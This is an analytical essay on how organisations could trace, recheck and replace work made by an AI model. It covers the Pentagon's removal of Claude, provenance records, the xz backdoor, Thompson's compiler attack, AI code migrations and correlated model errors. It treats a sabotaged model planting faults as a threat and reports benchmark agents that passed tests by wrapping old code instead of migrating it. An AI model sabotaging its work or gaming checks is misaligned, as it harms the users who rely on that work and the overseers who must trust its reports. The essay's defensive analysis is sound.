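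It isn't clear when Claude left Maven. Reuters reported on 19 March that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps colonel said the next day that the Corps wouldn't be using Claude in Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The colonel may have been describing policy for one service while the software still contained Claude. The accounts may also be about different events, since Palantir could have stopped sending questions to Claude long before it rebuilt the workflows built with Claude Code, if it rebuilt them at all. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the replacement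 models Sankar named, from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, but gives no date for the change.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that new models were simple to install, but the magazine expected that reworking everything around them would be harder (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Some Pentagon staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and others put off switching because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The head of one contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. If Sankar is right, the whole change took about seven months, so either the approvals went faster than usual or most of the changes didn't need a full certification.

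Some agencies and contractors also wanted to be able to bring Claude back quickly, a reasonable precaution while the courts were undecided. A court in California blocked one of the government's two designations in March. A federal appeals court upheld the other on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Whether the order covered Claude's past work

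The reported orders concern products and services in use. CBS News and Breaking Defense don't mention any instruction to find the code Claude had written or the intelligence reports it had summarised. The law behind the order that remained in force has the same focus. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that this law lets the government remove "covered articles" from federal information systems. A program that Claude helped to write isn't obviously a covered article.

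Contractors had more reason to worry about past work because they had to sign statements about it. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), the law firm Taft warned them that any use of Claude in proposals, deliverables or software for the Pentagon "may need to be disclosed or unwound" to keep those statements accurate. This is legal advice and doesn't show that anyone unwound anything. Some questionnaires later sent to contractors asked whether a deliverable was "powered by or integrated with" Anthropic's technology, according to Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). That description clearly covers a program that calls Claude whenever it runs, but probably not one that Claude wrote last year and that now runs without it.

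Leaving the old work in place makes sense if the dispute was over contract terms. It makes less sense if we take Davies's March memo literally. Davies warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with possibly catastrophic results, and if that made Claude's products dangerous, the code Claude had written would need checking too.

Even the list of products in use was hard to compile. Software companies often build on one another's services, so a contractor may not know that a tool it bought relies on Claude. Mayer Brown found that different offices sent contractors different forms with different deadlines, and that on one form a contractor could arguably tick either box. A careless answer could be a crime under the law on false statements. The model's past work is even harder to trace, because a paragraph that somebody pasted into a report two years ago doesn't leave the bills, accounts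 and network traffic that a product in use does.

### Identifying what the model made

To identify a model's work, an organisation needs a record of which model, and preferably which version, made each artifact. Software developers keep several records that provide only part of this information.

| Record | What it shows | What a recall would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Commit label | An agent took part in a saved change | Which lines it wrote |
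| Software bill of materials | Which components a program contains | Who or what wrote each component |
| Signed build record | Which source code a finished program came from | Who or what wrote that code |

Commit labels come closest to showing which code an AI wrote. Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit naming Claude as a co-author, but users can switch this off. Codex's name doesn't appear on its commits, and code that a programmer pastes from a chat window has no label. Labels can also cover changes the agent didn't make, since agents had made every substantive change in only about two-thirds of the labelled pull requests that Rahman and colleagues audited. Nobody knows what share of AI-written code has a label, because counting the unlabelled code would require another way to recognise it.

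A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components. The US government's 2021 minimum requirements for an SBOM include each component's supplier, name and version, but nothing about the tools its programmers used. Newer formats can also list AI models, mainly those that a product contains. Once someone knows which components are suspect, an SBOM would therefore help with the next step, tracing what depends on them. The European Union will require SBOMs for most products with digital elements from December 2027, but they only have to cover top-level dependencies. In January 2026 the US government dropped its general rule that agencies collect security statements from software suppliers, and left each agency to decide whether to ask for an SBOM.

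The service that turns source code into a finished program can sign a build record stating which code it used. Anyone can then check that the program they downloaded was built from the public source and not from something an attacker swapped in. The Python Package Index, the main registry for Python, reports that about 17% of uploads in 2025 came with such records. A build record can be used to trace a bad line of code to the finished programs that contain it, but it doesn't show whether a sabotaged model wrote the code.

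Documents are usually harder to trace to a model. US agencies publish inventories of their AI tools, and NASA's for 2025 listed two chatbots that used Claude, according to FedScoop. The Office of Personnel Management had disclosed that it used Claude for "summarization, drafting, and decision support". These entries show where to start asking, but they list no documents. New work may be even harder to sort. One defence official told Vincent that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before presenting it. If the model they used was compromised, everything that team had produced would be suspect, and nobody could tell from the rule which sentences the model had changed.

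When records are missing, a company can treat everything its teams produced while they had access to the model as suspect. This misses little but wastes effort. If the model wrote 3,000 of the 10,000 files that changed in those months, the company will check 7,000 files that the model didn't write. The model's provider may have logs that could narrow the search, but business customers often arrange for the provider to delete those within weeks.

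### Tracing its dependents

The xz case shows that a recall can be difficult even when the records are good. xz is a compression program included in nearly every version of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should, and traced the delay to a backdoor that Jia Tan had added to the two latest releases.

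Removing those releases was easy, but Jia Tan's earlier work was now suspect too. Joey Hess, a former developer of the Linux system Debian, counted at least 750 contributions and suggested going back to a version from before most of them. Another developer, Aurelien Jarno, pointed out that this would break at least three other packages that relied on functions added to xz since then, including dpkg, which installs and removes software on Debian. Debian went back only to a version from before the known attack, and that version still contained most of Jia Tan's contributions. xz's original maintainer, Lasse Collin, reviewed the project's code and published a cleaned release about two months after the discovery.

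In this case the project's history listed the suspect's changes under their name, everything was public, and the attack had barely reached ordinary users. A popular AI model would have contributed to a huge number of projects, many of them private. Their owners would have to trace the model's work themselves, and many wouldn't know to do so unless someone told them about the problem. Each owner would also face the gaps in the dependency graph described earlier, such as undeclared uses and copied patterns.

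### Ranking by harm

No organisation could recheck everything at once, so it would have to decide what to check first. A simple rule is to estimate the chance *p* that an artifact is bad, the harm *H* it and its dependents would do if it is, and the hours *c* needed to check it, and then start where *pH/c* is largest. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Artifact | Chance it is bad | Harm if bad | Hours to check | Expected harm per hour of checking |
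|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login code | 1% | $5,000,000 | 40 | $1,250 |
| Sales forecast | 5% | $200,000 | 20 | $500 |
| Invoice template | 5% | $2,000 | 1 | $100 |
| Internal chart | 5% | $100 | 0.5 | $10 |

The login code comes first even though it is the least likely to be bad and takes the longest to check. The case for starting there is stronger if the model planted faults on purpose, because a saboteur would choose places worth attacking. Raising the login code's chance of being bad to 10% raises its score to $12,500. But if an attacker had tampered with the model only for a week in June, when the work was done would matter more than what it was for. The ranking is therefore only as reliable as the investigation into what went wrong, which may have barely begun in the first days of a recall.

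The Pentagon's exemptions show how this ranking can conflict with an organisation's other needs. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Davies could let a unit keep using Claude after the six months for "mission-critical" activities with no viable alternative. That is sensible in a contract dispute, but if the model were sabotaged, those activities would be the first to stop, because a fault there could do the most damage. An organisation with no substitute for the model in its most important work faces a serious risk whether it stops that work or continues it, and it would do better to discover this before an emergency.

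### Replacing or rechecking

Someone has to be able to redo the work to replace it, and the new version may also have faults. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people who use a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. Using several would make it easier to drop one, and there would be less work to recall from each. But staff would have to learn the quirks of more models, and the company would need better records of which model did what.

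Rechecking keeps the artifact and tests whether it is sound. This can be slow for the work where AI was most useful. The military used Claude mainly to go through large numbers of intelligence reports faster than a human analyst could, a person familiar with the work told CBS News. Someone who distrusted the summaries would have to check them against the original reports, which would use up much of the time the model had saved. Rechecking would also come too late if a commander had already ordered a strike because of a faulty summary.

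It also matters who does the rechecking. The company shouldn't use the suspect model, and a newer model from the same developer may not be much better. The newer model may have learned from the suspect model's output, and traits can pass between models through training data that looks unrelated to them.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a version of this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a form that a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, and people usually compile a new version with the old one.

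Thompson showed that someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly adds a weakness whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the change, so the attacker also makes the compiler put the same hidden behaviour into any new compiler it compiles. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code. After that, people can read all the source code, find nothing wrong, rebuild everything from it and still get the weakness. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

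Almost nobody could follow that advice, but David A. Wheeler developed a practical defence called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler. The second compiler first builds the suspect compiler from its published source code. The result won't match the suspect file, because a different tool made it, but it should behave the same way. This new compiler then compiles the same source code again. If the suspect compiler was faithfully built from that code, the final file should match the suspect file exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden trick.

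In 2023 the developers of Guix, another Linux system, arranged to build their software step by step from a starting program of 357 bytes, which is small enough for a person to check. The process still ran on an existing operating system, so they still had to trust that system.

A recall of AI work fails in Thompson's way if the recalled model also produced the checks. Suppose a model wrote a payment program, its tests and the script that reports whether the tests passed. If the company replaced only the program, it would still rely on tests that may overlook the same weakness, so it should replace or independently check the tests first. Wheeler's exact comparison doesn't work for AI-written programs, however. A compiler can produce the same file every time from the same code and settings, but two AI models asked for the same function will usually write it differently. Both versions may be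 right, so whoever compares them has to look at what the programs do.

### Checking without trusting the maker

People may not need to remove an artifact if they can check it reliably without trusting its maker. The clearest example is a machine-checked proof. A program called a proof checker accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the rules. A proof that passes is valid even if a sabotaged model wrote it, so recalling it only requires running the checker again.

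The same method works for software. A programmer states precisely what a program must do, and a person or an AI proves that the code does it. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. After about six years of processor time, the few cases they had found of CompCert producing wrong code all came from parts that the proof didn't cover.

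A proof also depends on the statement somebody chose to prove. Suppose the statement for the rounding function is that its answer is a whole number of cents and within half a cent of the exact amount. For $10.005, both $10.00 and $10.01 satisfy it. If the tax rules require rounding half cents up, the function could round them down every time and still pass. A person therefore has to read the statement carefully, especially if the suspect model wrote it, and make sure the proof doesn't assume what it should show. But the statement may be only a few lines long even when the proof has thousands.

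The labor required has limited this approach. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C code, ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including developing the tools. AI can now write many such proofs, and even the suspect model could write them, since the check doesn't depend on the model's honesty. But most delegated work has no statement to prove, because there is no formal definition of things like a fair summary or a sensible grant decision.

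Checking that work independently means going back to something the model didn't produce, and each check covers only the part it tests. A clerk can look up a citation in the court's records, an accountant can recalculate a forecast from the original sales data, and a doctor can relabel a sample of scans without seeing the model's labels.

Confirming that no influence remains is the hardest step, because a finite number of checks can't establish it. Random sampling can put a limit on how much is bad. If a fraction *f* of the artifacts is bad, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *f* is larger than about 3/*n*. If a company checks 300 random artifacts and finds none that are bad, it can be fairly confident that no more than 1% are bad. With 40,000 artifacts, that still allows 400 bad ones. If reviewers notice only half of the faults,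 the limit doubles to 800.

Sampling is useful when faults are common and each does a little harm, as with a badly labelled dataset. It is unlikely to find a single planted weakness. If one of the 40,000 artifacts is bad, a random sample of 300 has less than a 1% chance of including it. A company that suspects sabotage would do better to check every artifact where one fault could be disastrous and sample only the rest.

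## Whether AI makes replacement cheap

A company that suspects one of 40,000 artifacts is bad may not need to find it if AI can cheaply rewrite them all. This is the best objection to worrying about dependence on AI work. If a team can replace any program within days, no program stays hard to remove, however much depends on it. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who wrote after AI had moved Bun, a large program, to another programming language: "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so."

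When code is easy to write, teams may also be able to avoid committing to the wrong design. According to willowbl00 (2026), in *Agents and Acquiring Debt*, a team can now try several designs and choose between them later, when it knows more. But willowbl00 also warns that easy rewrites disturb code that others are building on and leave people understanding less of it. Delaying the choice also helps only until someone outside the team starts using one of the designs.

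### Google's migrations

Google Ads stored many of its ID numbers in a format that can't go above about 2.1 billion, and some were going to run out. Moving an ID to a larger format means changing all the code that handles it. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers did this for 39 kinds of ID in twelve months. AI generated 74% of the 595 changes, though people then edited just over half of those.

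The developers estimated that AI had halved the time the migrations took, but they had helped to shape the system and nobody kept precise timings. An earlier migration of a single number by hand had taken about two years. Comparing the AI migrations with that one greatly overstates AI's advantage, because the smallest of the 39 migrations changed only 23 characters in one file.

Google checked each change by building the program, running its existing tests and asking the code's owners for approval. The approvals involved 306 reviewers in 149 teams. Sometimes the AI only reformatted the code or added comments, and the developers had to do the work themselves. For the two largest migrations, which made up half of all the editing, the owners introduced the new code slowly and watched for problems without help from the AI system.

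Reviewing was also the slow part when Google moved 5,359 test files to a newer testing library. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the move took three months and that about 87% of the AI's code went in unchanged. The team limited how many changes it produced each week so that reviewers could keep up.

Google's best-known figure comes from moving machine-learning models from TensorFlow, an older software framework, to a newer one called JAX. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made this 6.4 to 8 times faster, based on two models. One had taken an expert about 16 hours by hand and took about 2 hours with AI, including review and repairs. The other went from about 32 hours to 5.

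The evidence that the new versions behave like the old ones is weaker than Google's publicity suggests. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) say in the blog post *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* that the system verifies equivalence mathematically, by searching for the input on which the old and new versions differ most. Such a search can find differences but can't rule them out. According to the earlier technical paper, numerical comparison was too difficult to use as the main measure for real models. The researchers relied instead on an AI judge with a checklist, which mostly measured whether anything was missing. On the two largest models, the best version of the system satisfied 65% and 59% of the checklist items before people repaired its work. Many of the migrated models weren't yet in use, so subtle errors could still turn up.

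### Whole programs rewritten in days

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, and its command-line tool gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Bun was written in the language Zig, and its developers kept finding memory errors that another language, Rust, largely prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate Bun into Rust. This cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, so it had an interest in the project looking good. However, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside an installed copy of Claude Code, so the new version is certainly in use.

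Three other rewrites used similar methods. Willison (2026) reports on the rewrite of the part of the Ladybird web browser that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic (2026) describes an internal tool that its employee Mike Krieger moved from Python to TypeScript. The third is *pgrust*, one programmer's version of the database PostgreSQL, which *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* (2026) examines critically.

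| Program | Size of the new version | Time to write it | Main check against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine | 25,000 lines | 2 weeks | Output identical to the last byte |
| Krieger's tool | 165,000 lines | A weekend | Seven realistic tasks, then AI-written tests over four nights |
| Bun | About 780,000 lines | 11 days | More than a million checks in existing tests |
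| pgrust | 2.4 million lines | 13 days | 46,066 database queries |

All four required human work beyond the first instruction. Ladybird's developer steered the AI with hundreds of small prompts. Krieger ran the whole migration, threw away the result, improved the instructions and started again, keeping only the third version. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their procedures.

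The new code passed all of Bun's tests before Sumner merged it, but 19 faults that the old version didn't have turned up afterwards. One came from a line that looked the same in both languages. In Zig, the line ran a check and updated a list. Rust leaves that kind of check out of finished programs, so the list still updated in the developers' test version but not for users. The team has fixed all 19 faults and done 11 rounds of AI security review. The stable release came more than two months after the merge, so even in the most impressive case, writing the code took less time than getting it ready for release.

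Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust these tests to check a million new lines when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but the question is a good one. Part of the answer is that Rust prevents many memory errors even if the tests miss them, though it doesn't prevent errors like the list that stopped updating.

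pgrust's tests had larger gaps. They ran one after another, although PostgreSQL normally runs many of them at the same time, and with a setting that doesn't make sure data has reached the disk. They therefore say little about whether the database would keep its data after a crash. Its author says it isn't ready for real use.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists three conditions for repeating Bun's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and money to spend on AI. Many banks and governments still run decades-old COBOL programs, which probably meet the first two conditions less often. The people who wrote them may have retired, and the code may be the only full record of the rules it applies. AI could help by explaining the old code, but I expect that working out what a program should do would cost more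 than writing its replacement.

### How often agents manage it alone

Companies are more likely to publish rewrites that worked, so tests with a fixed set of tasks give a better idea of the failure rate. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 real programs to move to a different language, framework, platform or build system, with 6 to 30 hours for each and no human help. Out of 520 attempts, 88 completed the move and passed every prepared test. Six other agents then spent up to an hour each looking for differences from the original, and found some in 60 of the 88. The remaining 28, about 5% of all attempts, passed both checks.

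Another 30 attempts passed all the prepared tests without properly completing the move. Some agents had kept the old code and wrapped it in a thin layer of new code. That would be especially bad in a recall, because the company would think it had removed code that was still running.

*XStack* (2026) found somewhat better results for machine-learning projects. Agents succeeded in 21% of 140 attempts, or 31% after a second phase in which they got more information about the experiment they had to reproduce. No engineer corrected the agents' procedures, and Hong and colleagues didn't test Claude Fable 5, the model Sumner used. The results are fair evidence that a company can't yet leave AI to do a migration unsupervised, but they don't show what a good team can do with AI.

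### Translation keeps the faults

All the rewrites in the table used the old program as the standard of correctness. That works when the developers want the same behaviour in a new language, but a company recalling a program may distrust its behaviour. A faithful translation of a payroll program that underpays some staff will underpay them too. Sumner found a small example in Bun, where the translation had copied an old counting error from the Zig code.

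The alternative is to write the program from scratch, and pgrust's author tried that first. After two weeks the new database passed about a third of the tests. A few weeks later the author announced that it passed 96%, but then abandoned it for the translation. The comparison is imperfect because the author mostly used different AI models for the two attempts, but it suggests that starting again is harder, since a new program has to reproduce decades of small decisions that a translation copies.

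So translation, the cheapest kind of replacement, suits an outdated program better than a distrusted one. A company can translate a program with a known fault and correct the fault. If it distrusts the program's maker, it needs another source for what the program should do, such as the tax rules or the contract.

### Which parts of a recall get cheaper

AI has clearly reduced the work of writing a replacement, but this matters less than it seems when an artifact has many dependents. In the earlier currency module example, a replacement that took no work to write would raise the number of dependents at which recall stops being worthwhile from 120 to only 125, while halving the work of repairing each dependent would raise it to 320.

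AI can also do many of those repairs if the company controls the code, and it can help find what needs repairing. When Google removed settings left over from old experiments, a text search often missed the tests because they used a different name for the setting. The AI could usually match the names by reading both files. But Google's search for uses of the identification numbers stopped after five steps, and its tools for another migration missed some connections that programs made while running. A company with less orderly code would probably miss more, and no model can search a customer's private spreadsheet.

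Testing now takes much less work. Google's system wrote tests for every machine-learning model it migrated, whereas the experts working by hand hadn't written any for the two models in the time comparison. Hong and colleagues used agents as checkers, and when the agents found a difference, it typically took them 17 minutes.

Those differences show how hard it is to match undocumented behaviour. For example, one original program accepted a comma as the decimal point in times, but the new version treated such times as ordinary text. AI seems better at finding these details by comparing two finished programs than at preserving them while it writes. Repeatedly comparing the programs and fixing the differences should therefore reduce the work of matching the original, though the agents may not test the behaviour a particular customer relies on.

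Agreement with outside users is harder to automate. PostgreSQL has more than 1,600 extensions, add-ons that mostly come from other developers, and pgrust can't run the existing ones. AI could rewrite many of them, but their maintainers would have to accept the new versions and look after them. Some projects refuse AI-written code altogether. Bun's developers once made Zig's compiler four times faster for their own use and didn't offer the change to Zig because of its ban on AI contributions. (A Zig developer said the project would have rejected that change for other reasons too.)

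Approval is now a larger share of the work because the rest has shrunk. Google had to slow its AI down for reviewers, and the Pentagon took about seven months to change models, even though the new ones were reportedly simple to install. A company that lets AI do more of the approving also becomes dependent on AI for approval.

AI probably does least to change the effects on people, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. It could recalculate a million wrong benefit payments and draft the letters, but it can't restore the year a recipient lost to a cancelled grant, and someone still has to decide what a family is owed for a lost house.

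### When the replacement repeats the fault

A new version may also contain the fault that prompted the recall. If the same model writes it, whatever caused the first mistake may cause it again, and a model that planted the fault on purpose could plant another. Using a different model helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

Suppose a company has a new model rewrite 1,000 functions, 20 of which are wrong, and the new model also gets 20 wrong. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, the new model would probably repeat none of the original 20, or perhaps one. If half of them coincide, ten old faults remain and ten new ones appear. Comparing the two versions then reveals 20 differences, half of them improvements, but misses the ten shared faults because the versions agree on them.

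Several studies have measured how often models agree when they are wrong, mostly with multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that related models share more errors, but that even two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so as models improve, a second model may be less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

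These figures probably overstate the problem for software, because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) also found that, on questions all 37 of its models got wrong, some of the agreement came from errors in the test. But models share mistakes in code too. In one of the migrations that Hong and colleagues set, four different models each passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks and failed the same one, because the new website used slightly different addresses, which would have broken people's bookmarks. In another, five models failed the same one of 381 checks.

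### What can catch a shared fault

Tests catch a shared fault if the right answers come from an independent source, such as a tax office's published examples. Tests that record what the old program does can't catch it, and neither can tests that the new model writes from the same misunderstanding. A model can still catch some of its own mistakes. Sumner had separate copies of Claude review each piece of Bun without seeing the author's reasoning, and they found serious memory errors in code that looked fine. Such review should work better for occasional mistakes than for something the model consistently gets wrong, and I wouldn't rely on it at all if the model might be sabotaging the work.

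Comparing several models' answers works better for finding questions that people should check than for choosing answers by majority vote. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If people had checked every disagreement, they could have missed a shared mistake on at most 1.6% of the questions, though they might have had many disagreements to settle. The models should come from different developers where possible, and none should have been trained on the suspect model's output.

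A machine-checked proof can also rule out a shared fault, but for a recall it has to prove that the new program does what it should. A proof that the new program behaves exactly like the old one would guarantee that the old fault remains.

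## Using dependency depth to decide what to delegate

Delegated work is easiest to recall when nobody has built on it, so before delegating a task, a company could estimate how much other work will depend on the result. Published schemes for choosing what to delegate omit this estimate and are mostly based on whether an AI can do the task and whether anyone can undo the action itself.

### What existing schemes consider

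*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it, such as its complexity, its cost and how serious a failure would be. Two are directly relevant to recall. Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to check the result, and reversibility is how far anyone can undo the task's effects. For example, drafting an email is reversible, but sending one or deleting a database is not.

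Judging a task by whether it can be reversed makes sense at the moment an agent acts, but a draft can become hard to withdraw later. Suppose an AI drafts a definition of "active customer" for an internal report. Deleting it that afternoon takes a second. A year later, sales targets, staff bonuses and a bank loan agreement may all use the definition, although the task that produced it would still be classed as reversible.

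Tomašev and colleagues also exempt short tasks with predictable results and mild consequences if they fail, because the precautions could use more resources than the task is worth. The 11-line package left-pad would probably have qualified. When an error turns up long after a task is complete, they would lower the responsible agent's reputation score, which warns its next client but doesn't help the people already using its work.

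Users seem to worry about the same things. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students give five everyday tasks to an AI agent. The students readily let it search files and plan a schedule. When it had to email a professor, their trust averaged 3.10 out of 5, and their wish to approve the action first averaged 4.65. An email that leaves immediately is easier to worry about than a plan other people may rely on next month.

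Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions by agents running on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are reassuring about immediate accidents, but Claude classified each action in isolation, so a change to a shared library would probably count as reversible even if hundreds of programs later came to use it. People were also less involved in some of the work that others might build on. They were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. However, approving every step of a long task is impractical, and somebody may have reviewed the finished compiler.

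A recent index of what agents can do has the same gap. For *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two AI models rate 18,796 tasks from a US database of occupations. They estimate that people could delegate 35.2% of the world's working time at least partly to agents, and 2.5% completely. The four barriers to delegation they recorded are the need for physical presence, a legally accountable person, personal trust, and access to systems that agents can't normally reach. None concerns what happens to the work afterwards. For example, the models rated all the work of database designers and administrators as at least partly delegable, although much of a company's software may depend on how they set up its databases. This isn't a mistake in an index of technical feasibility, but a manager would need other information to decide what to delegate.

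*Metis AI* (2026) puts irreversibility first among its reasons why some tasks resist automation, and bases this on the value of keeping options open. Its example, a $500 million trade made with a single keystroke, is irreversible immediately, but the same reasoning applies to work that becomes irreversible slowly.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing natural land when the development is irreversible and its future costs and benefits are uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Someone who waits can choose after learning more, and economists call the value of being able to choose later "option value".

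Suppose an AI has written a demand forecasting model, and other teams want to build on it now. An audit will show in three months whether the model is sound, and there is an 80% chance that it is. Starting now would earn $10,000 during those three months. After that, a sound model would bring in $60,000, while an unsound one would cost $100,000, because by then too much other work would depend on it to remove it.

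The later benefit averages 0.8 × $60,000 − 0.2 × $100,000, or $28,000, so starting now is worth $38,000. If the company waits, it will use the model only if the audit finds it sound, so waiting is worth 0.8 × $60,000, or $48,000. Waiting is better by $10,000, even though starting now would make money on average.

If *B* is the benefit after the first three months and E means the average,

*option value = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)*

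Here the value is $48,000 − $28,000 = $20,000, which is more than the $10,000 the company gives up by waiting. Fisher points out that this value exists only if information will arrive and the decision-maker can postpone the choice. Without the audit, waiting would lose the company $10,000.

A cheap recall can remove the reason to wait. Suppose that after a bad audit, the company could recall the model for *R* dollars and avoid the $100,000 loss. Starting now would then be worth $10,000 + $48,000 − 0.2*R*, which beats waiting if *R* is less than $50,000.

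Waiting is also less attractive if people can discover faults only by using the work. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the Californian coast, where an exploratory well may be the only way to learn how much there is. By contrast, research on the medicinal uses of wild plants can go ahead without anyone developing the land. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's reminder that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, so irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against the benefits.

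Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies this to AI in general. Suppose adopting AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also causes damage of 3 in each period if it turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If society can stop once it sees the harm, Gans's model implies that full adoption is best as long as the chance of harm is below 49%. If society can't stop, the limit for full adoption at the start falls to 21%. (The draft's formula for the reversible case has a sign error, which the 49% corrects.)

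Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans attributes his disagreement with them to their assumption that society learns about the risks over time, however much AI it uses, whereas he assumes it learns through use. For AI-written software, both assumptions are partly right, because tests find some faults before release and others appear only in use.

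But a few users may be enough to find those faults. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that regulators choose between releasing an AI system immediately and testing it in a restricted setting first. After a test, they would decide whether to release or withdraw it. A company could likewise let 10 teams use an AI-written library for three months before offering it to the other 190.

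### A proposed rule

The following rule is a proposal that combines option value with the earlier model of recall costs. Nobody has tested it. A company should delegate a task if

*S > K + (p − q)R*

*S* is what delegation saves, and *K* is the cost of checking the AI's work. *p* is the chance that the checked work still contains a fault that people find only after others have built on it, and *q* is the corresponding chance for whoever would otherwise do the job. *R* is the recall cost when someone finds the fault, given by *r* + *cN* in the earlier model.

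Suppose a company could save $2,000 by having an AI write a shared library for handling dates. Replacing the library later would cost $2,000, plus $500 to repair each dependent. If the library has 200 dependents by the time a fault is found, recall will cost $102,000. With a 5% chance of a fault in unreviewed AI code, the expected cost is $5,100, much more than delegation saves. An $800 review that cuts the chance to 1% lowers the total expected cost to $1,820, just below the saving.

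People also make mistakes, which the calculation so far leaves out. If a human author's version has a 3% chance of a fault that is found late, unreviewed AI adds only 2 percentage points, or $2,040, so the two are almost tied. The human's code could also be reviewed, and the table assumes that a review would catch four-fifths of the faults in either version.

| Version | Extra cost of writing | Review | Expected recall cost | Total |
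|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unreviewed | $0 | $0 | $5,100 | $5,100 |
| Human, unreviewed | $2,000 | $0 | $3,060 | $5,060 |
| Human, reviewed | $2,000 | $800 | $612 | $3,412 |
| AI, reviewed | $0 | $800 | $1,020 | $1,820 |

In this example, reviewing the library matters more than who writes it. The case for review also depends less on the invented numbers than the choice of writer does. If unreviewed AI code had a 4% chance of a fault instead of 5%, it would be $980 cheaper than unreviewed human code, and few companies could estimate such rates to within a percentage point. The review pays for itself if it removes at least 0.8 percentage points of risk, whoever wrote the code.

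Depth affects the result less than reach does. The formula already counts any dependents that a long chain adds. The delay from six levels of repairs, which cost $12,000 in the earlier model, would add $600 to the expected cost of the unreviewed AI version, while the 200 dependents account for $5,000 of that expected cost. Depth would matter more if the errors did more damage each month, or if long chains led the company to undercount dependents.

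The rule also assumes that the company would carry out the recall. If leaving the fault in place cost only $70,000, the company would do that instead, and the extra 2 percentage points of risk from unreviewed AI work would add $1,400 in expected cost. Delegating without a review would then be slightly better than having a person write the library, also without a review. But the rule leaves out any harm the fault does before people find it, which would raise the expected cost.

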